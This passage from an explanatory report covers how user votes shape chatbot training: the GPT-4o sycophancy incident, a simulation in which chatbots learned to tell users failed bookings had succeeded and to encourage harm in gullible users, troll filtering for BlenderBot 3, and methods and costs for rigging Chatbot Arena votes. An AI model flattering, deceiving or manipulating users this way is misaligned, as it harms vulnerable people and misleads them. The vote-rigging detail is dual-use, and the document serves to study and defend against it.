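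In its second account, OpenAI was cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to improve the use of feedback, memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations) and the freshness of the training data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It said user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

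Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a blunter account in the newspaper, writing that the teams that investigated HH "discovered the culprit": the teams had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs signal and leaves everything else unchanged, which would show whether the signal caused the flattery.

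The votes may not explain everything. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal in the April update, the signal cannot have made the March version sycophantic, but it is unclear whether the signal was new. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data this way for the first time after collecting it for years. Yet in its first account, OpenAI described thumbs votes as an established part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. Neither account explains how the earlier use differed.

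The votes were therefore a probable contributor, and perhaps the main one, to a failure with several causes.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and other behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback on a model before release. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

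The last promise depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Return visits are an obvious candidate, but HH had done well on those too.

None of these changes removed votes from training. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, describes a new use for them. GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower one for hard problems, and a router chose between them for each request. According to the card, OpenAI continuously trained this router on measured correctness, how often users preferred its responses, and when they switched models. No known later statement from OpenAI explains whether thumbs votes still contribute to the reward for the chat models, or with what weight, but its data policy still allows such training.

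By October 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and faced at least 13 lawsuits over harm allegedly connected to it, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general rather than the April update specifically, which was in use for only a few days. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds, but commercial pressure towards sycophancy has remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

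### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Suppose, to simplify their result, that all agreeing answers earn the same reward, that all corrections earn the same reward, and that agreement leads by $\Delta$. If the model agreed in a share $p$ of its answers before training, its share $p'$ at the optimum is given by

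$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If honest users prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a bias few people would notice, that answer's Bradley-Terry lead is 0.20. A model that agreed with false beliefs in 20% of its answers before training would do so in 27% after training with $\beta$ at 0.5, and in 65% with $\beta$ at 0.1, which penalizes drift from the original model less.

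In reality, rewards vary within each group. When training is weak, the average rewards determine whether agreement increases. When it is strong, the highest-scoring answers matter most, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can then increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. If a model hardly ever agrees with a false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. They derive a penalty that lowers the reward for agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level, while otherwise changing ordinary training as little as possible. To use it, a developer would need a reliable way to tell when an answer agrees with the user.

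Real ratings do show such a bias. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis of Anthropic's public preference data, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might be undermining users' judgment, for instance by agreeing that someone was persecuting them or by writing personal messages that they then seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgment. This correlation does not show that Anthropic trained on those ratings.

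### A simulation of thumbs-vote training

Five months before the GPT-4o incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported much more extreme behaviour in chatbots trained on simulated thumbs votes. The researchers built four environments in which they expected approval and good advice to conflict.

| Environment | What earned approval | What the model learned |
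|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A pleasant experience after trying something risky, which improved later ratings | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
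| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Real users vote on few answers, and the researchers could not get the simulated users to vote that rarely. They therefore labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the method for single answers marked good or bad, then collected conversations with the new version and repeated the process.

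The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and at first it nearly always behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether it's all right to take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and describes the theft as a temporary loan. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

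Real users would not all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. When this minority made up 2% of users, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while advising the others properly. The researchers saw little sign of the effect weakening as the minority shrank, so 2% may not be the minimum.

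The model also learned to treat the two groups differently without the word "gullible". In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, whose only visible difference was their favourite colour, it learned to do so even faster. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

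Once a model can tell the groups apart, honest ratings from the 98% do little to restrain its behaviour towards the 2%. Similarly, votes on other questions did not protect the small product category described in the first section.

### The mitigations that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed public safety data into each round of training, but even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

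The second precaution was to use another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. The team tried several instructions for GPT-4o-mini, and a version that used the removed answers as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably across the environments.

The filter failed for two reasons. In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge flagged most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline examples that had passed the filter. If slightly more indulgent answers keep earning better ratings, training can make the model more indulgent than any example in the data. In the other two environments, the judge often missed the harm. For example, the filter stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant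 then began to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

### What later evidence adds

Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots with real users, and they chose situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded. The booking tool always failed, and they acknowledge that rewarding the chatbot after a user's harmful choice was unrealistic. Apart from the mitigation experiments, their training also relied on ratings alone, while OpenAI combines several signals. The results show what training on votes can produce, but not how often it does so in a product.

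The GPT-4o incident confirmed the milder part of the finding with real votes. OpenAI added them to the reward, the model became more agreeable, and offline tests did not reveal the change. Nothing published about the incident shows that GPT-4o had learned to single out susceptible users.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges the broader belief that sycophancy comes from preference tuning. The researchers measured sycophancy at every stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, the largest increase on a test of agreement with users' opinions came after preference tuning, during reinforcement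 learning with automatically checked answers.

This weakens any claim that sycophancy comes only from votes, and makes it more plausible that the other changes in OpenAI's update contributed. It is weaker evidence about live votes, because none of the three models trained on a continuing stream of them. Yang and colleagues also note that preference-tuned AI models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from preferences. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, on a measure based on the models' internal activity.

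### Why removing dishonest voters would not have helped

A filter against planted votes is designed to detect dishonest voters, such as accounts that act together or people whose ratings make no sense. It would not have reduced ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, because the users who approved of the flattery presumably meant it. A filter that gives more weight to voters who agree with the majority could even have made the problem worse, because where most people like a flattering answer, it would discount the votes of the minority who marked the answer down.

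Checks on the model's behaviour, such as sycophancy tests, a penalty on agreement and testers who can stop a release, have a better chance of preventing flattery. They do not replace checks on the voters, because a sycophancy test, like Meta's safety reward model, would not detect a planted preference for one seller's vacuum cleaner.

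## BlenderBot 3: separating helpful raters from trolls

In August 2022, Meta put an experimental chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website. Its researchers planned to train later versions on visitors' conversations and votes. They expected some visitors to sabotage this, as users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay had done in 2016, so they developed filters for dishonest feedback. They published their methods and data, which few companies have done.

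### What users could report

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every message. A user who pressed thumbs-down also picked a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, looked like spam or advertising, or other. The bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could report a promoted product with the advertising option, but in an early test they chose it for only 0.12% of the largest model's messages, or about eleven in total.

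Only adults in the United States could take part. They had to accept terms that allowed Meta to publish their conversations, but they could untick a box to withhold any of them. Meta removed identifying details and eventually released more than 353,000 conversations with about 155,000 pieces of feedback. Meta trained new versions of the bot in large batches instead of updating it immediately after each vote, which left time to filter the data first.

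### How much of the feedback was hostile or wrong

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, examined 227,637 conversations from the first fifteen weeks. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. By this definition, about 26% of the conversations were adversarial. A small advertising test before the launch had attracted far less hostility, so the share of trolls probably depended on the press coverage as well as on the bot.

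To check whether the votes were reliable, the team paid crowdworkers to judge some of the same messages. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the team used the majority view. The crowdworkers called 90% of the liked messages good, but they also approved of 82.5% of the messages that had no vote, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down was more informative, because the crowdworkers approved of about 49% of the disliked messages, an average weighted by how often users gave each reason for their dislike.

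The half of the thumbs-down votes that crowdworkers disagreed with were not necessarily dishonest, since the user had asked the question and may have known better than a crowdworker whether the answer helped. The level of agreement also depends on how one combines the crowdworkers' judgments. In an earlier, smaller comparison, Shuster and colleagues treated a message as bad if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Under that rule the crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes, while under the majority rule they agreed with 90% of the likes and 51% of the dislikes.

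Hostile users still voted fairly honestly. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked in adversarial conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. But they also approved of fewer of the bot's unrated messages in adversarial conversations (77%, compared with 85%), so most of the gap reflects worse answers rather than worse votes. A filter that discards hostile users' votes will therefore lose many sincere ones.

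### Judging an example or judging a user

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of removing bad feedback. All but one start with cross-validation. The researchers split the data into parts, train a model on all the parts except one, and have it predict the labels in the remaining part. A user's label is suspect if it contradicts the model's prediction.

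The simplest methods evaluate each example separately. All but one use cross-validation to find suspect examples, then either delete them or reverse their labels. The exception, soft bootstrapping, keeps every example but replaces its label during training with a blend of the label and the model's current prediction. This reduces the influence of labels that disagree with the model's predictions.

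User-based methods rely on the fact that trolls tend to repeat themselves. One deletes everything from a user whose share of suspect labels exceeds a threshold. Another does the same and then also deletes suspect examples from the users who remain. A third gives each example $x$ a trust score that combines its own plausibility with that of the user's other examples:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the user's other examples})$$

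Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the user's other examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the method deletes anything scoring below 0.5. If a label has an $f$ of 0.4 and the user's other labels average 0.9, it scores 0.65 and the method keeps it. If the user's other labels average 0.3, the same label scores 0.35 and the method deletes it.

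### The experiment and its error rates

Ju and colleagues tested these methods on simulated trolls. The task was to learn to tell safe messages from offensive ones, using 200 labelled messages split among users, about ten each. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Other trolls marked every message safe. "Gaslight" trolls supplied only offensive messages, worded to be hard for a classifier to recognise, and marked them all safe.

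The researchers then tested the trained classifiers on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table shows each classifier's error rate, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Reverse suspect labels | 6% | 23% | 18% | 29% |
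| Delete suspect examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 16% | 21% |
| Delete suspect users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Delete suspect users, then suspect examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Combined trust score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Deleting whole users worked less well against standard trolls than deleting single examples. It throws out the correct labels that a troll who lies 80% of the time also supplies, and losing them hurts in a training set of 200 examples. It also keeps every false label from any troll who stays under the threshold. Deleting users first and then single examples addresses both problems and did best, with an error rate of 12%. It found 83% of the troll examples, compared with 68% for the example filter alone.

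The best method also deleted a lot of good data, since only 54% of what it removed came from trolling. When there were no trolls, the same filter raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

No method improved on ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most made the classifier worse. The method that deletes suspect users removed only troll data, but the error rate still rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect the methods failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind. Cross-validation compares a user's labels with everyone else's, which only works if honest users have labelled similar messages.

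The study is a limited guide to votes. Its users labelled messages as safe or unsafe rather than rating a chatbot's answers, half the users were trolls, and each troll acted alone. The researchers also tried two methods on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and again the method that considered the user as a whole did better. But that test measured how well the methods found poor messages, many of them rude, and did not involve votes.

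### Filtering the real votes

In the follow-up, Xu and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether crowdworkers would call a message good, and tested them on messages on which three crowdworkers agreed. A model trained on 94,428 thumbs votes from users was right 80.7% of the time. After the team deleted all votes from users who disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0%. If the test messages came from the 8% of crowdworker labels that the team had set aside, there were at most about 1,800 of them, so the improvement amounts to at most about two dozen messages and could easily be chance.

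Paid labels helped more than filtered votes. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes raised that only to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworker labels because the same kind of rater also labelled the test set. Even so, a company that can afford a few thousand trusted labels may gain more from them than from cleaning a much larger set of votes.

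To train the new chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, the team used a reward model and a safety classifier to label the old bot's messages as good or bad, then dropped the good examples from users who had written unsafe messages. The team did not train it directly on users' votes, which had produced no significant gain in a smaller model. Crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of the new version's answers, up from 85.3%. In live conversations, users liked 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for the old version. How much the user filter contributed is unknown, because the team trained no full-size version without it.

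Meta later went in another direction, and kept the adversarial examples in the data when it trained the Meta AI chatbot on hearts.

### The filtering steps, and who documents them

A company that wants to train on votes can check them in five stages, starting with the cheapest. Google, Meta and others have each documented parts of this process, but none has documented all of it.

The first step is to check accounts and voting rates, which catches scripts and people who vote hundreds of times a day or under many names. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* argues that public rankings of models need this kind of bot protection, and Chatbot Arena's tests for suspicious voters are part of the same step. These checks can wrongly flag honest enthusiasts who vote a lot and people who share an internet connection, such as students in a classroom or employees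 on a company network. Google's privacy notice for Gemini mentions detecting fraud and abuse but gives no details.

Next, a company can remove duplicates and prompts that follow a template. This catches a campaign that submits one question over and over. Meta documents this step for its AI characters, though not as a defence against abuse. The filter also discards honest repetition, because many people ask the same popular question and some services offer ready-made prompts for users to click on.

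The third step compares voters with trusted raters. It catches trolls who vote against obviously good responses and people who click at random. Ju and colleagues used it on their own crowdworkers, hiding a conversation with a known answer in each batch of work and discarding everything from workers who got it wrong. The filter for BlenderBot 3x was a weaker version, because it compared users with a model trained on other users. Both versions penalise honest people with unusual tastes, and can mistake an expert who sees an error that most raters miss for a careless voter.

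A model or a person can then review the remaining votes along with the conversations they came from. Google says trained reviewers examine some of the feedback from the Gemini app. Meta used classifiers for both BlenderBot 3x and the heart experiment. Reviewers can catch approval of harmful, false or absurd answers, but they may also throw out sincere votes on dark fiction, slang or jokes they don't understand. Borderline examples got past the AI judge in the simulated thumbs-vote experiments, and a reviewer would have even less reason to object to a recommendation of an ordinary product.

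The last step is to test the trained model before release. This doesn't exclude any honest voters, but a failed test can hold back a version that also learned from everyone's legitimate preferences. OpenAI, Cursor and Meta all document such tests. They detect broad changes in behaviour but will miss a planted preference for one brand unless someone thought to include questions about that kind of product.

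There is especially little public information about the first three steps. Google's AI Studio feedback policy names no filter for abusive votes, and neither do OpenAI's and Anthropic's data policies. These documents are meant to inform users about privacy, so the omission doesn't show that the companies lack filters. Companies also have a reason to keep their filters secret, since anyone planning to plant votes could read a published description.

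### compar:IA: a public vote without accounts

The French government runs compar:IA, a service that lets anyone put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the service opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 pairwise votes by February 2026. The government publishes the votes so that others can train and evaluate models on them, and it tells visitors on the home page that their choices will help improve future models. When the team surveyed people who had requested the data, eight of the 25 who replied said they used it for training.

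Visitors don't need an account. They tick a consent box, and the service keeps only short-term session IDs. This protects privacy and encourages people to take part, but it limits any user-based filter to the votes of a single session, since someone who returns the next day could have a new ID.

Termignon and colleagues describe one automatic filter in detail. The service uses a language model to detect personal data and leaves out any conversation that seems to contain some, along with its votes. This removes about 5% of conversations. According to the compar:IA (2026) description of the conversation dataset, the service deliberately keeps toxic and sensitive content so that researchers can study it. Termignon and colleagues do not describe a filter for planted votes, though they acknowledge that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

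Stricter checks would be awkward here because schools and universities use the service widely. The team expects more than 1.5 million students to reach it in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills. A class of thirty may send the same question from one network within a few minutes, and a crude voting campaign would look the same. The service also suggests prompts to its French users, but these account for less than 6% of queries.

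Hiding the models' names until after the vote helps protect the rankings, because voters can't simply pick their favourite company. But someone who wants to promote a vacuum cleaner can still vote for answers that name it. A developer who downloads the votes and trains on them therefore has to look for this pattern without knowing which votes came from the same person.

### Why a patient group is harder to detect than a troll

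Trolls give a filter plenty of evidence by being rude or repeatedly contradicting everyone else. Someone paid to promote a product has no reason to do either, and can vote honestly except on the few answers that matter to the client.

This invented example compares a troll with a patient voter. Suppose an honest user disagrees with the filter's model on one vote in five, and the filter deletes any user who disagrees on at least 9 of 20 votes. The troll votes falsely 80% of the time, as in the experiment. The patient voter casts 18 honest votes and 2 planted ones, and the model disagrees with both planted votes.

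| Voter | Average disagreements in 20 votes | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 4.0 | 1% |
| Troll | 13.6 | 99% |
| Patient voter | 5.6 | 5% |

Ten patient voters would cast 20 planted votes, the same number that reversed the verdict on the product question in the first section. The filter has about a 59% chance of deleting none of the ten. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but most of the people it deleted would be honest users, because honest users far outnumber the patient voters.

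The assumption that the model disagrees with planted votes is also optimistic. With the planted votes included, 28 of the 40 votes on that product question were for "better", so a model that has learned from them would predict that answer. An example-based filter would then flag the 12 honest "worse" votes, and deleting them would leave only "better" votes. Honest votes on similar questions could prevent this, but a narrow product category may have few. Gaslight trolls defeated the filters in a similar way, by labelling a kind of message that no honest user had labelled.

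The group differs from ordinary users in how its members are connected. For example, accounts with little in common may all approve of the same product in the same month. To see this, a company must compare accounts with each other, topic by topic, and must have kept enough information to do so. Even then, the pattern can have an innocent explanation. Customers who like a newly launched product may all praise it in the same week, and their votes look the same as paid votes.

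## Chatbot Arena: planted votes, vote filters and companies that tune for votes

Researchers have studied coordinated voting in detail on Chatbot Arena. Like compar:IA, it is a public website where visitors choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in May 2023. The project later became a company, LMArena, which now calls itself Arena. Willison notes that people now evaluate billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores. This gives companies a reason to manipulate the votes in favour of their own models.

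### How the site ranks models

A visitor types a question, and the site sends it to two randomly chosen models. The visitor reads both answers and chooses one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the names were still hidden. Visitors can also compare two models they pick themselves, and the site collects those votes for research.

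The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and rescales the scores to resemble chess ratings. One point on the scale in the first section equals about 174 Arena points. If one model leads another by 100 Arena points, voters should prefer it 64% of the time.

The leading models are usually much closer than that. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese news site, gives the ranking for November 9 to 15, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points (±10) after 4,273 votes, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1,522. A four-point lead means voters should prefer Carbon 50.6% of the time, so ITHome treats the two as tied. Only six points separated fourth place from eighth.

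By August 21, 2026, the text ranking covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an overview by the Iranian news agency Mehr News. Even with that many votes, someone who wants to move a model up one place only has to close the gap to the next model, which may be a point or two.

### How the votes reach developers

The site also shares votes with the companies whose models it ranks. In its March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) promised developers testing an unreleased model the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered early data access to developers "who wish to improve their models". They would receive the conversations that included their own model's answers, sometimes without the opponent's name. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026),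 Arena still shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models so that developers can improve their models.

The site also publishes some of its data, which anyone can train on. A planted vote can therefore change a model's ranking and also end up in a training set.

In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. The announcement does not specify whether the companies train on the votes or only use them to choose between model versions.

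### Hidden names, bot checks and a test for unusual voters

Chatbot Arena's first defence is to hide the models' names and discard votes where an answer reveals one. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by 2024 the site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users. At that time it was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs.

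The researchers behind that paper came from Google, Berkeley and other institutions and worked with the site's operators. They also designed a test for voters whose choices depart from the usual pattern. It assumes that honest users tend to prefer the same models. The site first uses past votes to estimate the probability $P(x_i)$ that an ordinary user would make each choice $x_i$. It then measures how surprising a voter's $n$ choices are as a whole:

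$$T = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i)$$

Finally, it simulates many ordinary voters and flags anyone whose $T$ would occur among them less than 1% of the time.

Suppose a voter has judged ten pairs, and ordinary users prefer the stronger model in each pair 75% of the time. An ordinary voter's $T$ averages about 11, while someone who always picks the weaker model scores 28. The test would flag anyone who picks the weaker model at least seven times, which an ordinary voter does in about one of every 285 sets of ten votes.

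In the researchers' simulations, the test caught voters who always favoured one model and chose at random between the others. It missed voters who followed the public ranking when their favourite wasn't involved, because those votes looked normal. These voters resemble the patient voter in the previous section, who votes honestly except where it matters.

The researchers therefore suggest publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking. The site can recognise anyone who copies it, because they will repeat its deliberate errors. But larger errors make the ranking less useful to everyone else. The idea also conflicts with openness, because anyone who has all the votes can calculate the true scores. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the public ranking from July 2025. Under its current rules, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data", though it still says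 that outsiders can use this to audit the ranking.

### What it would cost to move a model

The same researchers estimated how many votes an attacker would need, after first testing whether models could be identified when their names were hidden. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognise a given model by the words it used. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models.

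They then simulated an attacker who votes for a model whenever the classifier recognises it and otherwise does nothing. They added these votes to the site's historical record and recalculated the ranking.

| Change in the ranking | Planted votes | Pairs of answers the attacker must request |
|---|---|---|
| Second place to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Fifth place to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
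| First place to second (voting against a rival) | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because the attacker can't choose which models appear. With 129 models and two in each pair, a particular model appears in about one of every 65 pairs. This helps defenders, since someone who requests 45,000 pairs of answers is easier to notice than someone who casts 696 votes.

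The researchers express the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{detector}} + \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ the number that the site allows per account, and the three values of $c$ are the prices of the classifier, an account and a single action. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing. The attacker pays only for the classifier, about $440.

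Each defence raises one of the other terms. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, especially if the site asks for a phone number. A rate limit lowers $m$. If the site allowed 100 requests per account, moving from second place to first would take 450 accounts. CAPTCHAs add a small cost to each action, because attackers can pay services to solve them.

Ignoring repeated questions could be the most expensive defence for an attacker. The classifiers work best on questions whose answers the attacker has already collected, and the researchers estimate that preparing each new question costs about $2.20. For 45,000 requests, that comes to about $99,000. This would deter a hobbyist, but a company that hopes to win customers by ranking first might consider it cheap. A company can also recognise its own model's answers more easily than an outsider can.

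No defence stops an attacker who pays many real people to vote. The researchers accept this, and aim only to make manipulation expensive.

### Why votes on other models also help

An attacker who votes only when one particular model appears wastes more than 98% of the requests. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes between other models can also raise that model's ranking.

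An invented example shows why. An attacker wants to move model T above its rival, R. Each has 100 votes, all from comparisons with a third model, X. T won 60 and R won 62. If X's score is fixed at zero, R has 85 Arena points and T has 70. The attacker then plants four votes for X against R. R now has 62 wins out of 104 and its score falls to 68, which puts T ahead even though none of the four votes involved T.

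Votes can also raise T's score indirectly. If X wins more votes against other models, its score rises, and T's earlier wins over X count as wins over a stronger model. Because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, any vote can affect any model's score to some degree.

Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. For each new pair, their program chose the vote that would most help the promoted model. Planting 20,000 of these votes raised models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the program voted only on the promoted model's own answers. In one test, the promoted model never appeared, but it still rose from 92nd place to 86th or 87th, depending on the method. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

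They also report that "only hundreds" of new votes can improve a model's rank, but their main simulations used 20,000. Hundreds may be enough to move a model up one place when the next model's score is almost the same. The large gains were for models far down the ranking, where many models have similar scores, so they don't show that a model could reach first place as easily. The main tests also assumed that the attacker always knew which models were answering.

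In a more realistic test with 25 models, the program had to identify them with a classifier that was right about 79% of the time. It raised the promoted models by about five places on average when it could use the full record of past votes, which also lets outsiders check the ranking, and by about three when it had only the published scores.

The team then tried three defences. Suspending people who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest method. The test for unusual voters caught some of the more complex methods but had trouble detecting the one that used only published scores. The third defence discarded any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on the scores, and reduced the gain from the best methods to six or seven places.

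This last filter also discards honest votes. If a model should win 25% of its votes against a stronger one, the filter throws out all of those wins, and the stronger model appears unbeatable. Min and colleagues tested limits between 10% and 30%. The stricter limits stopped more manipulation but would also discard more honest votes for weaker models.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Which model ranks first can depend on very few votes, even when nobody cheats. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm the result.

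In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, just two decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In both votes, one of the versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a vote pulls harder on a score the further the result is from the prediction. If a model is expected to win 90% of the time, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up.

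Huang and colleagues applied the same check to other rankings, including one of basketball teams:

| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
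| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench's ranking is more stable, which the researchers think may be due to its 80 carefully written questions and its expert judges. It also includes only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely. Basketball games have clear winners, yet removing 17 of them changes the top team. When removing a few results changes first place, it shows that the top two competitors are close, but it is little evidence of whether the votes are honest or careless.

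Huang and colleagues searched for the two most damaging votes to remove after all the results were in, while an attacker can add votes but not delete other people's. Their finding therefore also doesn't mean that two planted votes could control the live ranking, but it shows why a difference of a few points deserves little attention.

Careless voting has a milder effect. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

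*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) connects such problems to the older theory of elections. In its tests on the site's data, dishonest voting, entering extra candidates and choosing the questions strategically all worked as manipulation. However, the data set was smaller than the full ranking, and the main results assume that the attacker can identify the models. Of the three methods, companies can use extra candidates openly.

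### Testing many versions in private

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. If voters don't like a version, the developer can withdraw it without making its score public. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that this gives large companies an unfair advantage. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Google had tested ten between January and March, and Amazon seven.

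Private testing can raise a score in two ways. The first is luck. Every score contains some random error, so a company that submits several equally good versions can publish the one that happened to score highest. The more versions it submits, the higher the top score is likely to be.

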